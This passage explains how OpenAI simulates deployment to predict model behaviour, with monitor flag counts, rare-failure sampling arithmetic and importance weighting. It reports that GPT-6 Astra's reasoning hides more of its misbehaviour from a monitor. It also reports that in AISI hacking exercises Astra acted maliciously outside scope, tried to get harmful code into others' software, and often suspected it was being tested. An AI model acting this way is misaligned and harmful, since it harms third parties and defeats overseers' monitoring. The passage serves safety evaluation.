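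For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's answers for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This gap is unlikely to be chance. But the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI's other tests showed that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning does about theirs. Astra could therefore have received fewer flags partly because its misbehaviour was harder to see. OpenAI also warns that results from its own employees' tasks do not directly measure safety for outside customers.

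### Rare failures and new abilities

Random sampling rarely finds rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that a random sample of 1 million contains no example of it is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about ten times a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. To have a 95% chance of including even one before release, the team would need a sample of about 30 million conversations, and would then have to recognise the failure in the audit. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would be absent from 37% of samples of 200,000 messages.

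The search for new kinds of misbehaviour after GPT-5.4's release had a higher threshold. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would recognise any new kind that appeared at least ten times among 700,000 conversations. A kind that occurs once in 35,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new, but that result covers only misbehaviour at least this common. It also depends on the assumption that the audit would recognise such misbehaviour, which nobody has tested on a wide range of faults.

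The researchers suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are likely, then correcting for this with importance weights. Suppose a failure occurs only in conversations about explosives, which make up one in 1,000 conversations, and affects one in 10,000 of those. A sample of 1 million conversations about explosives would contain about 100 failures. Giving each a weight of 1/1,000 recovers the overall rate of one in 10 million. This works only if the team already suspects where the failure occurs and the log contains enough conversations of that kind.

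Reweighting the old prefixes does not help if none of them gives the new model an occasion to use a new ability. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method can handle a sudden change in what models can do. New products, connections to other software, world events and seasons can also change what people ask for. For these reasons, OpenAI presents the simulation as an addition to tests in which experts deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

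GPT-6 Astra shows why such tests are still needed. It can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The UK's AI Security Institute gave it difficult, simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When Astra was not told whether the internet was off limits, it took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, including attempts to get harmful code accepted into other people's software. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it is unclear whether it would do the same in reality. Replaying more everyday coding tasks would probably not have revealed this behaviour, because few of them resemble these exercises.
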